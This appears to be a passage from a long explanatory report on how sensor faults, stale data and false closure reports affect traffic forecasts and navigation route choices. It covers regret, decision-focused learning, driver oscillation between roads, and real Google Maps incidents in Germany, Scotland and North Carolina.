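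The method barely changed accuracy on clean data. The models' average squared error changed by 0.005 or less on three of the data sets and fell by 0.013 on the Traffic data set, where the untreated models with available figures had errors between 0.45 and 0.73.

Yu and colleagues train two copies of a model. The first, the teacher, learns from complete data. The second, the student, receives the same data with gaps, and training penalizes it whenever its forecasts or its internal representation of the traffic differ from the teacher's. A further penalty pushes the student to represent the same moment in the same way however many readings are missing. One model can then handle changing levels of missing data, whereas many earlier methods needed a separate model for each level. The main drawback is that the teacher needs complete data. The researchers argue that this is reasonable because sensors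 usually work when they are new, but complete data may be hard to get on an old network like California's.

Adversarial training prepares a model for the worst case instead of a typical one. In each round, an algorithm searches for the small change to the input that increases the forecast error the most, and training then adjusts the model to reduce the error on that altered input. Formally, it chooses the parameters θ that minimize the largest loss L(f(x + δ; θ), y) over all changes δ up to a set size, where x is the input, y the true traffic and f the model. In *SAFER-predictor*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) applied a version of this to traffic forecasts with missing and noisy data. They first train the model on ordinary data, so that it learns normal traffic patterns, before starting the adversarial rounds. They report stable and accurate forecasts under several kinds of disturbance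 and derive an upper bound on the error for a given level of noise.

Lin and colleagues trained their model with and without adversarial training. The adversarially trained version was slightly more robust to random noise, but the two performed almost identically with missing data. The researchers do not explain why. One plausible reason is that adversarial training usually protects against small changes spread over many readings, while a dead speed sensor coded as zero produces one very large change, 7.7 standard deviations in the PEMS04 example.

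Windmann and colleagues found the same split when they tested a standard form of adversarial training. It reduced sensitivity on the air-quality and wind-power data, where noise was the main problem. On the Traffic data, where gaps and frozen sensors did the most harm, it made the models more sensitive to their worst fault, although it lowered their error on fault-free data by an average of 0.020. Averaging the forecasts of several models reduced errors most consistently. On the Traffic data, it lowered the squared error by 0.017 without faults and by 0.037 under the worst fault, but it requires running several models instead of one.

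A method that makes forecasts more accurate on clean data can also increase their error when sensors fail. One widely used technique rescales each stretch of input by its own mean and spread to help a model adapt when the general level of the data shifts. In tests by Windmann and colleagues on the Traffic data, it reduced the error on clean data by 0.063, the most of the seven methods, so a developer who compared them only on clean data would have chosen it. But it raised the error under the worst fault by 0.071.

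## When does a wrong forecast change the route that is chosen?

A wrong forecast changes the chosen route only if it puts the routes in the wrong order. If a planner expects a motorway trip to take 36 minutes and it takes 30, the predicted arrival time is wrong, but the driver loses no time as long as the planner still ranks the motorway first. The sensor-failure tests measured forecast error, which does not always lead to a worse choice of route.

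The usual measure of decision error is regret, the extra travel time of the chosen route over the best route. Liu (2026), in the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning*, writes it as c·w(ĉ) − c·w(c). Here c lists the true travel times of all the roads, ĉ lists the forecast times, and w(·) is the route a planner would pick given a list of times, written as a one for each road it uses and a zero for each road it doesn't. The first term is the true duration of the route the planner picked, and the second is that of the best route. Regret is never negative, and it is zero for any forecast that ranks the best route first, however wrong the forecast times are.

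### A motorway and a back road

Suppose a motorway takes 30 minutes and a back road takes 34. The planner picks the back road only if its forecast errors favour that road by more than 4 minutes in total. If each forecast has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the error in the difference between the two forecasts has standard deviation σ√2. The chance of a wrong choice is Φ(−4/(σ√2)), where Φ(x) is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of x. Each wrong choice adds 4 minutes to the trip.

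| Standard deviation of each error | Chance of a wrong choice | Average regret | Average time promised | Average time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 8% | 0.3 min | 29.9 min | 30.3 min |
| 5 minutes | 29% | 1.1 min | 28.7 min | 31.1 min |
| 10 minutes | 39% | 1.6 min | 26.1 min | 31.6 min |

Doubling the error from 5 to 10 minutes adds only half a minute to the average regret. At worst, random errors would make the planner pick each road half the time, which would lose 2 minutes on average. A bias can do more damage. If the only error is that the motorway forecast is always more than 4 minutes too high, the planner picks the back road on every trip and loses 4 minutes each time. A motorway forecast that is too low by the same amount does no harm, because the motorway was already the better choice.

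An error that both routes share doesn't change which one the planner picks. If rain adds 10 minutes to both forecasts, the planner compares 40 with 44 and still picks the motorway. The same is true if every forecast is 20 percent too high. Partly shared errors can still change the choice, but less often than independent ones. With 5-minute errors, the chance of a wrong choice is 29 percent if the errors are independent and 10 percent if their correlation is 0.8.

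The faults that matter most are therefore those that affect one route but not the alternative, such as a dead speed sensor recorded as zero. If the dead sensor leads the model to forecast 10 miles per hour on a single mile of a motorway that is flowing at 60, the forecast travel time rises by 5 minutes and the planner switches to the back road. A milder error would have to affect much more of the motorway to cause the same switch. If the motorway is 30 miles long, for example, the forecast speed would have to be about 7 miles per hour too low along all of it.

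The effect of a wrong forecast depends on the gap between the routes' travel times as well as the size of the errors. The planner often picks the slower route when the two are almost equal, but this adds little time, while a larger gap makes mistakes rarer and adds more time when they happen. For independent 5-minute errors, the average regret peaks at about 1.2 minutes, when the gap is a little over 5 minutes.

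### How errors add up along a route

A route forecast adds up the forecasts for its segments, so its error depends on whether the segment errors cancel. If each of m segments has an error with standard deviation s, and any two of these errors have correlation ρ, the total error has standard deviation s√(m + m(m − 1)ρ). This is s√m if the errors are independent and s·m if they are perfectly correlated. For 100 segments with s = 6 seconds, these are one minute and ten minutes. Even a correlation of 0.3 gives 5.5 minutes.

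Travel times on neighbouring road segments are strongly correlated. Sokolov and Soyer (2026), in *Bayesian Dynamic Gamma Models for Route-Level Travel Time Reliability*, studied 8.26 miles of a Chicago motorway, using hourly readings from 16 sensors on Wednesday afternoons and evenings in 2019. Adjacent segments had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8, and even distant ones had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4. The whole stretch took 28.8 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 8.2 minutes. The published figures for the separate segments imply a standard deviation of about 2.9 minutes if the segments were independent and 9.6 if they were perfectly correlated, so the measured value was much closer to the second case. Methods that assumed independence produced ranges meant to contain 90 percent of the observed times, but these contained only 34 to 37 percent.

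Those are correlations between travel times, and a good forecast would anticipate part of the shared variation. The remaining errors still seem to accumulate along a route. *PAtt* (2026), which describes an arrival-time model based on past speed patterns, reports that the model's average error in minutes rises roughly in proportion to route length.

Accumulated error matters less when choosing between routes that overlap. If both routes begin with the same ten miles, any error on those miles appears in both totals and cancels in the comparison. The predicted arrival time is still wrong, but only errors on the stretches where the routes differ can change the choice. For two long routes through different parts of a city, an error anywhere on either route can change it.

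### Why the trip tends to take longer than promised

In the table above, the average trip takes longer than the planner predicted, although the forecasts for each road are right on average. This happens because the planner picks the route with the lowest forecast, and a forecast is more likely to be the lowest if it is too low.

Choosing the route with the lowest forecast tends to underestimate travel time. Suppose two routes are equally fast and their forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation (σ) of 5 minutes. The average gap between the forecasts is 2σ/√π, or 5.6 minutes. The lower forecast is half the gap below their average, so it is 2.8 minutes too low on average. Neither route is a wrong choice, since they are equally fast, but the driver will usually arrive later than forecast.

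Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and described it for decisions in general. One of their examples, quoted in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, has three equally good options with independent errors of one unit. The option that looks best then turns out 0.85 units worse than estimated on average, which would be about 4.2 minutes for 5-minute errors. The average shortfall therefore grows as a planner compares more candidate routes, although it grows less when the routes share roads, because they then share errors too. The effect also shrinks as the true values of the options move apart, as Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction to their published figures. For the motorway and the back road, it is 2.4 minutes instead of 2.8.

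Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate towards what was likely before the data arrived, and moves it further when the data is noisier. For example, if a road usually takes 35 minutes, with a standard deviation of 5, and a live estimate of 25 minutes has an error with the same standard deviation, the adjusted estimate is 30. The correction can also change which road is chosen when one has poor data and the other has good data, because a surprisingly fast time from an unreliable source counts for less.

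A machine-learned forecast may already include some of this correction. Training on past trips pushes a model toward predicting the average outcome given its inputs, and a model that did this perfectly would not, on average, underestimate travel times on the routes it ranked first. But how heavily it weights its inputs depends on the errors in its training data. If sensors start failing more often after training, the model will rely on them too much, and its predicted times for those routes can become too low again.

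### What studies of route choice have measured

Few studies measure route choice under bad data, and most relevant work from 2024 to 2026 covers only part of the question. The most direct evidence concerns stale data. In *Low-Rank Cyclostationarity Predictive Routing*, Singer, Bistritz and colleagues (2026) used 13 months of travel times on about 5,000 stretches of main road in Seoul to simulate 4.6 million trips of at least 30 minutes. The researchers used a planner that chose the route again at every junction, and compared each trip with one that the same planner made using current data.

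| Travel times the planner used | Average regret | Regret exceeded on 10% of trips | Regret exceeded on 1% of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same time the day before | 2.52 min | 6.94 min | 17.71 min |
| Same time the week before | 2.32 min | 6.49 min | 16.50 min |
| Typical pattern for that time of the week | 1.23 min | 3.91 min | 11.85 min |
| Ten minutes old | 1.15 min | 3.55 min | 10.29 min |

A typical weekly pattern was nearly as good as ten-minute-old data and about twice as good as the previous day's data, probably because averaging removes the accidents and jams of any particular day. A planner that loses its live feed should therefore use averages instead of an old day's readings. With ten-minute-old data, the typical trip lost about a minute, but one in a hundred lost more than ten.

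The study's benchmark planner reacts to current data, so it does not always choose the fastest route. It can commit to a detour just before the jam clears, and the planner using typical patterns was faster on about a quarter of trips. The researchers filled gaps in the data before the test, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of missing readings.

*Joint upper-bound coverage and route-choice utility* (Long, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared forecast accuracy with the quality of the resulting route choices in Beijing and Chengdu. The study used a fixed set of 150 pairs of starting points and destinations in each city, with three candidate routes per pair, and replayed 14 days of recorded speeds. The planner generated many possible travel times for each candidate by adding past forecast errors to the predicted speeds. It then picked the route with the lowest 90th percentile,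 the time that only a tenth of the generated times exceeded.

In Chengdu, better speed forecasts improved routing decisions only slightly. Replacing one forecasting model with another cut the average speed error by 15 percent, reduced the share of trips that exceeded their time budget by 1.5 percentage points, and shortened the average trip by 7.5 seconds.

A second change made the planner's uncertainty estimates more accurate but its routes worse. The researchers raised the upper estimates until all three candidate routes would finish within them about 90 percent of the time. With the better Chengdu model, they did so in 91 percent of cases, up from 74 percent. But the share of late trips rose by 0.9 points, because the adjustment penalized uncertain routes more heavily and sometimes ranked a slightly faster one second. The planner changed its choice on 17 percent of trips. Most of these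 changes did not affect whether the trip was late, but 756 trips became late and only 273 were no longer late. In Chengdu, about 60 percent of the changes came from the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps between the two leading candidates. In a supplementary Beijing test, the figure was 83 percent.

Simpler rules did better than the adjusted one. In Chengdu, choosing the route with the lowest average time gave a regret of 0.35 minutes, compared with 0.41 for the 90th-percentile rule and 0.48 for the adjusted rule. Long and colleagues used public speed data that its providers had already smoothed and filled in, so their experiment doesn't show how sensor faults would affect the choices.

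Research on traffic-light control, a related problem, offers some hints. *When better traffic forecasts fail to improve signal control* (2026) found that more accurate forecasts could coincide with worse control. One explanation is that a 4 percent gain in accuracy need not occur at the few junctions where the controller has a real choice. *MDRC* (2026) tested control with half the sensor data missing. Reconstructing the missing readings improved travel time compared with doing nothing, even when the system failed to notice 40 percent of the gaps. The result was not compared with control using complete data.

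Nobody appears to have published a test that feeds real sensor failures into a route planner and measures the regret in minutes, but a method for doing so already exists. *Predict-then-Optimize Framework for Public Transport Line Redesign under Fluctuating Traffic Conditions* (2026) trained a speed forecaster, collected its errors, and drew from them at random to create realistic wrong forecasts for testing bus lines. This avoids the motorway example's simplifying assumption that errors are normally distributed. Smet (2025), in *Simulating Classification Models for Ex-Ante Evaluation of Predict-Then-Optimize Methods*, simulates predictions at chosen levels of accuracy before anyone builds a model, to find out how accurate it would need to be. Adding up the regret from individual errors approximates the total well for some problems, but it becomes less accurate when several errors interact,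 as they probably would in route planning when an outage affects many neighbouring sensors.

### Training a forecast on the quality of the choice

A developer who wants to minimize regret can train the forecasting model to reduce it directly, which is called decision-focused training. Liu illustrates the idea with two routes, one with a fixed cost and one whose cost depends on a variable such as the weather. A straight line fitted to all the data matches the costs well but puts the switch between routes at the wrong point. Another line fits the data much worse but crosses the fixed cost at about the right place, so it leads to nearly perfect choices. By the same logic, extra data is most useful near the point where the best route changes.

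Regret is hard to train on because small changes in a forecast usually don't affect it. Suppose the motorway really takes 30 minutes and the other route takes 34. Raising the motorway forecast from 30 to 33 leaves regret at zero. Once the forecast passes 34, regret jumps to 4 and stays there. Training adjusts a model by following the slope of the error, and the slope of regret is almost always zero.

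*Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) replaces regret with a related loss, called SPO+, whose slope can guide training. For the two-route example, a common form of it reduces to max(0, 4 − g), where g is the forecast advantage of the motorway in minutes. The loss is 4 at a tie, 3 if the forecast advantage is one minute, and zero if it is at least the true 4 minutes. Training therefore increases a forecast advantage that is too small, even when the forecast already favours the right route. In the paper's experiments on shortest paths and investment portfolios, the largest gains came when the model was too simple to describe the real relationship.

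Liu explains that when a model can represent the true relationship, training on regret can require more data than training on forecast error, because regret discards much of the information in each example. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) trains on forecast error but removes the parts that can't affect the decision, such as an error shared by every route.

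Most of this work assumes that the model's inputs are correct. Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan (2026) dropped that assumption in *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*. They trained models on clean data from an artificial network of 10 points and 30 links, then tested them on 100 copies with corrupted inputs. The average regret, in the units of the artificial costs, was 32.5 for the standard SPO+ method and 10.3 for their robust version. A third approach predicted the worst plausible cost for each link separately, rather than being cautious about the choice between links. It did worse than both, with regret mostly between 38 and 85.

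Their robust version adds a penalty to the predicted cost, and the penalty is smaller when a shipment is split over several paths. A single car can take only one route, so the same penalty would favour routes with fewer segments, however good or bad the data for those routes. The improvement may therefore not carry over to navigation.

### What average regret leaves out

A planner with a low average regret can still send a driver into danger. If one trip in 10,000 leads onto a flooded road and the driver arrives an hour late, the average regret rises by about a third of a second, far less than the differences between the methods above. Regret measured in minutes also doesn't include any injury to the driver.

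*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) gives more weight in training to the cases with the largest regret, which should help with rare long delays, such as the worst one percent of trips in Seoul. But the method still considers only what the planner's objective measures, and a planner that minimizes time has no term for a hazard missing from its data. The forecast may even make the dangerous road look better. If nobody is driving on a flooded lane, there are no slow speeds to record, and a system that falls back on historical averages will show the lane as clear.

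A planner can account for danger by minimizing travel time plus a penalty for risk. *Adopting Road-Weather Open Data in Route Recommendation Engine* (2025) describes systems that estimate each road segment's risk from past data and add it to the total being minimized. This handles known, recurring risks, such as a bend with many accidents, but it can't account for a bridge that collapsed last night and hasn't been reported.

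Uncertainty about closures also differs from uncertainty about travel times. Liu shows that when only the costs, such as travel times, are uncertain and are simply added up, a planner needs only their averages. Averages can mislead when it is uncertain which options are available. A road that is open nine days out of ten may have an excellent average travel time, but a driver can't use it on the tenth day.

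## What happens when many drivers follow the same false or stale report?

The regret figures so far treat travel times as fixed, so a driver's choice of road doesn't affect how fast that road is. This is reasonable for one car, but a navigation service gives similar advice to everyone heading the same way, and its users can fill the road it recommends. If the advice is based on a stale report, drivers can switch back and forth between two roads and meet a queue each time. After a false closure report, they keep taking the detour until somebody corrects the record, which on Google Maps has taken from a few hours to, by residents' account, at least a month.

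Accurate traffic data can also cause this kind of crowding. In 2017, navigation apps repeatedly sent drivers off congested highways and through the narrow streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, and the traffic kept residents from getting out of their driveways. In the cases below, by contrast, the main road was open.

### False closures on Google Maps

In early May 2025, Google Maps showed motorway tunnels in the German state of Thuringia as closed, according to CarSifu's *Google Maps causes 'chaos' in Germany by falsely reporting motorways closed* (2025), a motoring site's copy of a report by the news agency DPA. Google corrected the directions after the police complained. An undated summary of what appears to be the same fault, Particle.news' *Google Corrects False Tunnel Closures in Thuringia on Maps*, counts four tunnels and puts the correction later the same day. The police and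 Autobahn GmbH, which runs Germany's motorways, confirmed that the tunnels were open and traffic was normal, so drivers had taken unnecessary detours. Google attributed the error to its reliance on several data sources but did not identify the faulty one.

A much larger failure followed on 29 May, the Ascension Day holiday, when many German families were leaving for a four-day weekend. Google Maps marked motorways around Hamburg, Berlin, Frankfurt and other cities as closed, and parts of the Netherlands and Belgium seemed to have the same problem. People contacted the police, who could not confirm the closures in Hamburg, Frankfurt, Mainz or the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. Engadget reported that drivers looking for other routes caused queues elsewhere. By the afternoon, the map showed only genuine closures. Google told DPA that it was reviewing the information and removing incorrect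 closures, but would not comment on specific cases. Mistaken reports from individual drivers are unlikely to have produced so many closures in three countries at once. A shared data feed or a fault in Google's own software seems likelier, though nobody has confirmed either.

On 10 March 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed the southbound A3 motorway as closed between Niedernhausen and the Wiesbaden interchange for more than half a day. Many drivers left the motorway and tried to continue through the city, and the effect there was worst at rush hour, according to the City of Wiesbaden's *False Report Circulated for Hours*. Andreas Kowol, the head of the city's transport department, complained that Google took hours to make a correction that it should make within minutes. The city's statement doesn't give a cause or include a reply from Google.

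In September 2026, Google Maps falsely showed the A9, the main road north from Perth in Scotland, as closed and sent drivers onto a single-lane country road through the villages of Guay, Tulliemet and Ballinluig. Traffic in both directions soon overwhelmed the road, and some drivers had to reverse to get out, according to *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026), which draws on a BBC report. Other drivers sped past houses, which put residents in danger. Some villagers could not leave their homes, and the disruption lasted a whole weekend, according to *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026). Google said it had fixed the problem, but users reported that the traffic continued days later. deCourville does not give a cause for the false closure.

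In an earlier episode on the same road, corrections to the map did not last. During roadworks between Perth and Luncarty, Google Maps showed the A9 as closed, although it stayed open throughout, and sent traffic through villages such as Almondbank. The council and residents contacted Google many times. Each time, the map showed the road as open but reverted to closed within a couple of days, a local councillor told The Courier, a Scottish newspaper. The councillor also reported damage to parked cars and the loss of pets, and a resident's son said the problem had lasted at least a month. Google did not confirm the cause but said it had done background work to fix the problem. Each correction may have changed the map but not the feed behind it, so the next update restored the closure.

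On Italy's Brenner motorway, Google Maps told drivers between Bolzano and Trento to leave at the Egna toll booth and continue on the state road, according to 9colonne's *Phantom closure on the Brenner highway yet another Google Maps error*. The motorway's operator said that the road was open. The only work under way was maintenance of the road surface, which narrowed the carriageway. In both places, the error may have begun when a person or a program recorded a partial restriction as a full closure.

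People outside Google drew attention to the errors in Thuringia, on the German motorways and near Perth, although an automatic check could have used data from phones still moving along a "closed" road. The harm is hard to measure because none of these accounts gives the number of diverted cars or the hours lost, and smaller errors on quieter roads probably never reach the press.

### Two roads and a thousand drivers

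Accurate but old reports can also do harm, as a small example shows. Two roads lead to the same town. Each takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it, and 1,000 drivers make the trip each morning. If 500 take each road, everyone arrives in 15 minutes, and nobody can save time by switching. Traffic researchers call this a Wardrop equilibrium, in which all routes in use take the same time and no unused route is faster.

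Suppose 1,000 drivers all take whichever of two roads was faster in the last report. On the first morning they all choose road A, which takes 20 minutes. The report then shows 20 minutes for A and 10 for the empty road B, so the next morning everyone chooses B, and B takes 20 minutes. They all switch roads after every report. Each report is accurate for the morning it describes, but the drivers who follow it expect a 10-minute trip and get a 20-minute one.

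The harm depends on how many drivers follow the report. If a share p of drivers follow it and the others split evenly between the roads, the recommended road carries 500(1 + p) cars and takes 15 + 5p minutes, while the other takes 15 − 5p minutes. The average over all drivers is 15 + 5p² minutes.

| Share following the last report | Time on recommended road | Time on other road | Average over all drivers |
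|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.5 min | 14.5 min | 15.05 min |
| 30% | 16.5 min | 13.5 min | 15.45 min |
| 50% | 17.5 min | 12.5 min | 16.25 min |
| 100% | 20 min | 10 min (empty) | 20 min |

The loss grows with the square of p, so an app that guides a tenth of the traffic delays the average driver by only three seconds, even if its reports are always one step behind. The same app could delay the average driver by five minutes if everyone used it. At every level of use, drivers who follow the advice do worse than those who ignore it.

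This example favours the people without an app, because it assumes they already spread out evenly. Real drivers often crowd onto the road they know, and live guidance can then relieve it. *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (2024) simulated a mixture of drivers who changed route on an app's advice and drivers who kept to the fastest path they knew. Traffic improved when between 30 and 60 percent followed the app. The study also modelled congestion as an epidemic, in which jams spread to other roads and then clear, and found the best ratio of spreading to clearing when 40 percent followed the app. The range probably depends on the road network and on how fresh the app's data is.

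A service with many users can avoid the problem by giving them different advice. *Urban traffic dynamic rerouting framework* (2021) warns that giving the same guidance to drivers with similar destinations tends to move a jam elsewhere. It describes an earlier algorithm that finds several short routes and balances the cars among them. Each driver's best choice depends on what the others do, so *Traffic flow splitting from crowdsourced digital route choice support* (2020) models commuters who follow an app as players in a congestion game, where an option gets worse as more people choose it.

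### How old can the report be?

The crowd swings because too many drivers respond to one report before the next one replaces it. Having fewer drivers switch after each report can stop the swings without fresher data. Suppose that after each report, 5 percent of the drivers on the slower road switch for every minute of difference. If road A has 600 cars and road B has 400, A takes 16 minutes and B takes 14, so 10 percent of A's drivers (60 cars) move. The split becomes 540 to 460. The next report shows a gap of 0.8 minutes, so about 22 cars move and the split becomes 518 to 482. The imbalance keeps shrinking toward zero with each later report.

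If 30 percent of the drivers on the slower road switch for every minute of difference, a small imbalance grows instead. When one road starts with 510 cars and the other with 490, the fuller road carries 521 cars after one report, 544 after two and 599 after three, and each report changes which road is fuller.

In this example, a small imbalance between the roads shrinks only if less than 20 percent of the fuller road's drivers switch per minute of difference in travel time. If the fuller road has x cars more than 500, it is x/50 minutes slower. Let a be the share of its drivers who switch per minute of difference. When x is small, about 500 × a × x/50 = 10ax cars move, and the new imbalance is x(1 − 10a), which is smaller in size than x only if a is below 0.2.

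The longer a report stays up, the more drivers act on it. Suppose that, for each minute of difference in travel time between the roads, 2 percent of the drivers on the slower road switch in every minute that the report is displayed. The share reaches 20 percent after ten minutes, so the service must update the report more often than every ten minutes. The limit would be five minutes if drivers switched twice as quickly, or if each road slowed by one minute for every 50 cars instead of every 100.

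In *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information*, Fischer and Vöcking (2005) model a road network in which a notice board shows travel times and updates at fixed intervals. There are so many drivers that no single one affects traffic. At random moments, each driver considers another route and switches with some probability. The paper proves that traffic can oscillate forever if drivers always switch to the route the board ranks fastest. More frequent updates make the swings smaller but do not end them.

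Traffic settles at a Wardrop equilibrium if the board refreshes often enough and the chance that a driver switches routes is at most α times the time saving the board shows, for some fixed number α. The longest safe interval between updates is inversely proportional to α, to the steepest rate at which any road slows as cars join it, and to the number of segments in the longest route. A service that can't get fresher data can therefore reach the same stability by making its users less likely to switch for a given time saving.

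The guarantee is hardest to meet where it matters most, on roads close to capacity. Each extra car slows these roads sharply, so the rate in the formula is large and the permitted interval is short. The proof also assumes that the number of drivers stays constant, which isn't true as rush hour builds up. However, the formula gives only a sufficient condition, so traffic may also settle with older data than it allows. The delays of the live probe feeds in the Atlanta test would be well inside the ten-minute limit of the two-road example, but the time drivers need to reach the road adds to the total delay.

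An update can be recent and still mislead if it covers only part of a road. *Routing Around the Queue* (2026) simulated cars that shared travel times with one another and chose between a direct road and a bypass 6 percent longer. In heavy traffic, queues raised the direct road's travel time from a nominal 161 seconds to 339. The researchers suspect that a car heading for the bypass could receive an update covering only the first stretch of the direct road, up to its first traffic light. Because the missing stretches would in effect count as taking no time, the direct road would look faster than the bypass until congestion on the rest of it was reported. Many cars with the same partial update could then turn back into the queue together.

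The benefit of rerouting in that simulation also depended on how bad the queue was. In heavy traffic, moving more than half of one stream of cars to the bypass cut the whole fleet's emissions by 3.28 percent. In light traffic, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from random variation, because the direct road had little delay to avoid.

### Why a false closure does not correct itself

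A stale travel time is corrected crudely, because the next measurement records the queue and sends drivers back, which can make them swing between the two roads. A false closure has no such feedback, because the planner won't recommend a road it has excluded, however long the queue on the detour grows. Its users stay on the detour for as long as the closure remains in the data.

The detour may also be much smaller than the road it replaces. Suppose the main road still takes 10 minutes plus one minute per 100 cars, while a village lane takes 12 minutes plus one minute per 10 cars. With correct data, about 73 of 1,000 drivers would end up on the lane, and both roads would take a little over 19 minutes. If the planner wrongly shows the main road as closed and just 200 drivers take the lane, the lane takes 32 minutes and the main road takes 18.

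The average trip in that example rises by only about a minute and a half, because most drivers ignore the app and find the main road a little emptier. But each driver on the lane loses almost 13 minutes, and the average doesn't include the people who live there. The formula also understates the delay on the lane because it assumes a steady increase per car. On a real single-lane road, cars that meet head-on may be unable to pass at all. Drivers on the A9 detour had to reverse for this reason.

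False closures can also produce misleading evidence about the main road. The planner gets its speeds from its users' phones, so it receives fewer readings from a road when they leave it. On a busy motorway, enough drivers may ignore the advice to keep supplying data, but on a quiet road the false closure could remove most of the readings that would show it is open.

### Fabricated traffic

A person can also create a false report on purpose. The best-known case is a 2020 art project by the German artist Simon Weckert, who pulled a handcart holding 99 phones through Berlin. Google Maps showed a traffic jam on streets that were almost empty. deCourville lists the project among the service's earlier errors but notes that it was not entirely Google's fault. The phones really were moving at walking pace, but the service wrongly treated them as 99 slow cars.

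Averaging reduces ordinary noise but gives no protection here, because all 99 readings were wrong in the same direction. A false jam can then sustain itself for a while by driving away the real cars whose normal speeds would have contradicted it. It should fade within minutes once the slow readings stop, whereas a reported closure can remain for days after its source has gone.

Research on the systems behind the map display has generally found that an attacker does not need to control most of the data. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2016), Gang Wang and colleagues showed that software posing as many separate phones could place false events and congestion in Waze, a navigation app that depends on its users' reports. Their proposed defence used evidence that devices had been physically close to one another. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal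 Traffic Forecasting Models* (2022), Fan Liu, Hao Liu and Wenzhao Jiang altered the readings of a chosen subset of road sensors and made forecasts up to about two-thirds less accurate. These later experiments used recorded data, and the attacker chose the sensors carefully, so random faults of the same size would probably do less damage.

### The ten-city test

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes an experiment that measured how strongly one planner can affect traffic when its company deliberately changes its advice. Google's researchers altered the routes that Google Maps recommended in ten large US cities over six months. In each city, they selected about 100 road segments with recurring congestion and penalized them in the planner's route calculations. The planner then recommended another route for a trip through one of these segments if one was available with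 a similar travel time and similar kinds of road. Fewer than 2 percent of observed trips received a different recommendation.

The researchers alternated between days when they changed the routing for a whole city and days when they left it alone. They didn't randomize individual trips because drivers share the roads. If half the drivers had received new routes, the other half would also have had emptier roads, and comparing the two groups would have missed much of the effect.

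Speeds on the targeted segments rose by a median of about 2 percent, and fuel consumption there fell by 0.5 to 1.0 percent. Across all the segments that the change affected, including those that received the diverted cars, speeds rose by about 0.35 percent, and by 0.5 percent in the morning and afternoon peaks. Travel times fell by 0.7 percent, according to the news site SFGate, as quoted in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026). On a half-hour trip, that is about 13 seconds. The gain was largest in cities such as Los Angeles, where the team targeted highways and speeds rose by about 4.6 percent.

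Another two-road example shows how penalizing one road in a route planner can shorten the average trip without delaying anyone. Suppose the motorway takes 10 minutes plus one minute per 100 cars, and a longer road always takes 20 minutes. If 1,000 drivers each look for the fastest route, they all end up on the motorway, which then also takes 20 minutes. If the planner moves 20 drivers to the longer road, they still take 20 minutes, while the other 980 take 19.8. Moving 2 percent of the drivers shortens the average trip by 1 percent. Real roads near capacity can respond more sharply. Michael Manville, an urban planning professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who did not work on the study, told SFGate that diverting a few vehicles from a bottleneck on the verge of a long delay has a noticeable effect.

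The change resembles a data fault because the planner added a penalty to the expected travel time of certain roads. A false closure acts as an unlimited penalty. The test moved only drivers who had a good alternative and spread them over many roads, whereas the false closure on the A9 sent drivers onto one lane regardless of how long it took. The test's benefits are therefore a poor guide to how much harm an accidental error would do, but they show that a planner can change speeds across a city by changing a small share of its advice.

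It is unclear whether the test slowed the drivers it rerouted. Arora and Kreidieh say the alternative routes had similar travel times, but they do not report those drivers' times separately. Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed the cities or the drivers about the test. Alexandre Bayen, a co-author of the study, warned that a larger intervention could fail because faster roads attract more driving until the congestion returns, so the researchers kept the changes small.

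The speeds a route planner measures depend partly on the routes it recommended earlier. If it forecasts a jam and sends enough drivers elsewhere, the jam may never form, and the forecast will look wrong in the record even though the advice worked. A model trained on such records may learn that the road usually stays clear and stop diverting drivers from it. Changing the routing rule can also make forecasts less accurate, even if every sensor works, because the model was trained on data collected under the old rule.

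A false closure can leave a similar error in the planner's data after somebody corrects the report. Suppose traffic on a village street normally moves at 30 miles per hour but slowed to 5 during one false closure. Unless the operator removes that day from the record, a 17-week average like the one in Google's 2021 model falls by about 1.5 miles per hour for that hour and weekday, and stays too low until the 17 weeks have passed.

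## What happens when the map shows a road that can no longer be driven?

A map that still shows a road after it has become impassable can lead drivers to their deaths. In 2022 a man in North Carolina drowned when his car went off the edge of a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. His family says that Google Maps directed him there, although a resident had twice told Google that the bridge was gone. Darkness, weather or missing barriers may also have contributed to this case and the similar ones below, so it is hard to say how much of the harm came from the map.

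Traffic data gives a planner no warning of a missing bridge, just as it gives none of a flooded lane that nobody is using.

### The bridge over Snow Creek

On 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson stayed behind to clean up after his daughter's ninth birthday party at a friend's house in Hickory. His wife says he entered his home address in Google Maps before he left, according to WCNC Charlotte (2023), a local television station. The trip home was about 4.3 miles through a neighbourhood he did not know, and it was dark and raining. His Jeep went off the broken end of a bridge and fell about 20 feet into Snow Creek. State troopers found it upside down in the water the next morning and believed he had crashed at about 11 p.m., WCNC Charlotte reported at the time.

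A storm had washed out the bridge, one of two ways into the neighbourhood, in July 2013, and nobody repaired it. About eight months after the flood, WSOC-TV, another local station, named the developer Shook Tarlton as responsible for the road, but the company said it had been unaware of the problem. Three years after the flood, WCNC found that still no one accepted responsibility and that the street had no lights. The county and the state's transport department say they have no authority to fix the bridge because the road is private. The family's lawyers say the developers never handed the roads over to the state or arranged for their upkeep. The original developer's company had dissolved by the time Paxson died, according to *Google sued for negligence after man drove off collapsed bridge* (2023), an Associated Press report republished by the public broadcaster WHYY.

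The lack of an owner probably affected the map as well as the bridge. Route planners get much of their closure data from road authorities, but no authority managed this road, so residents were the people most likely to tell a mapping company about the gap.

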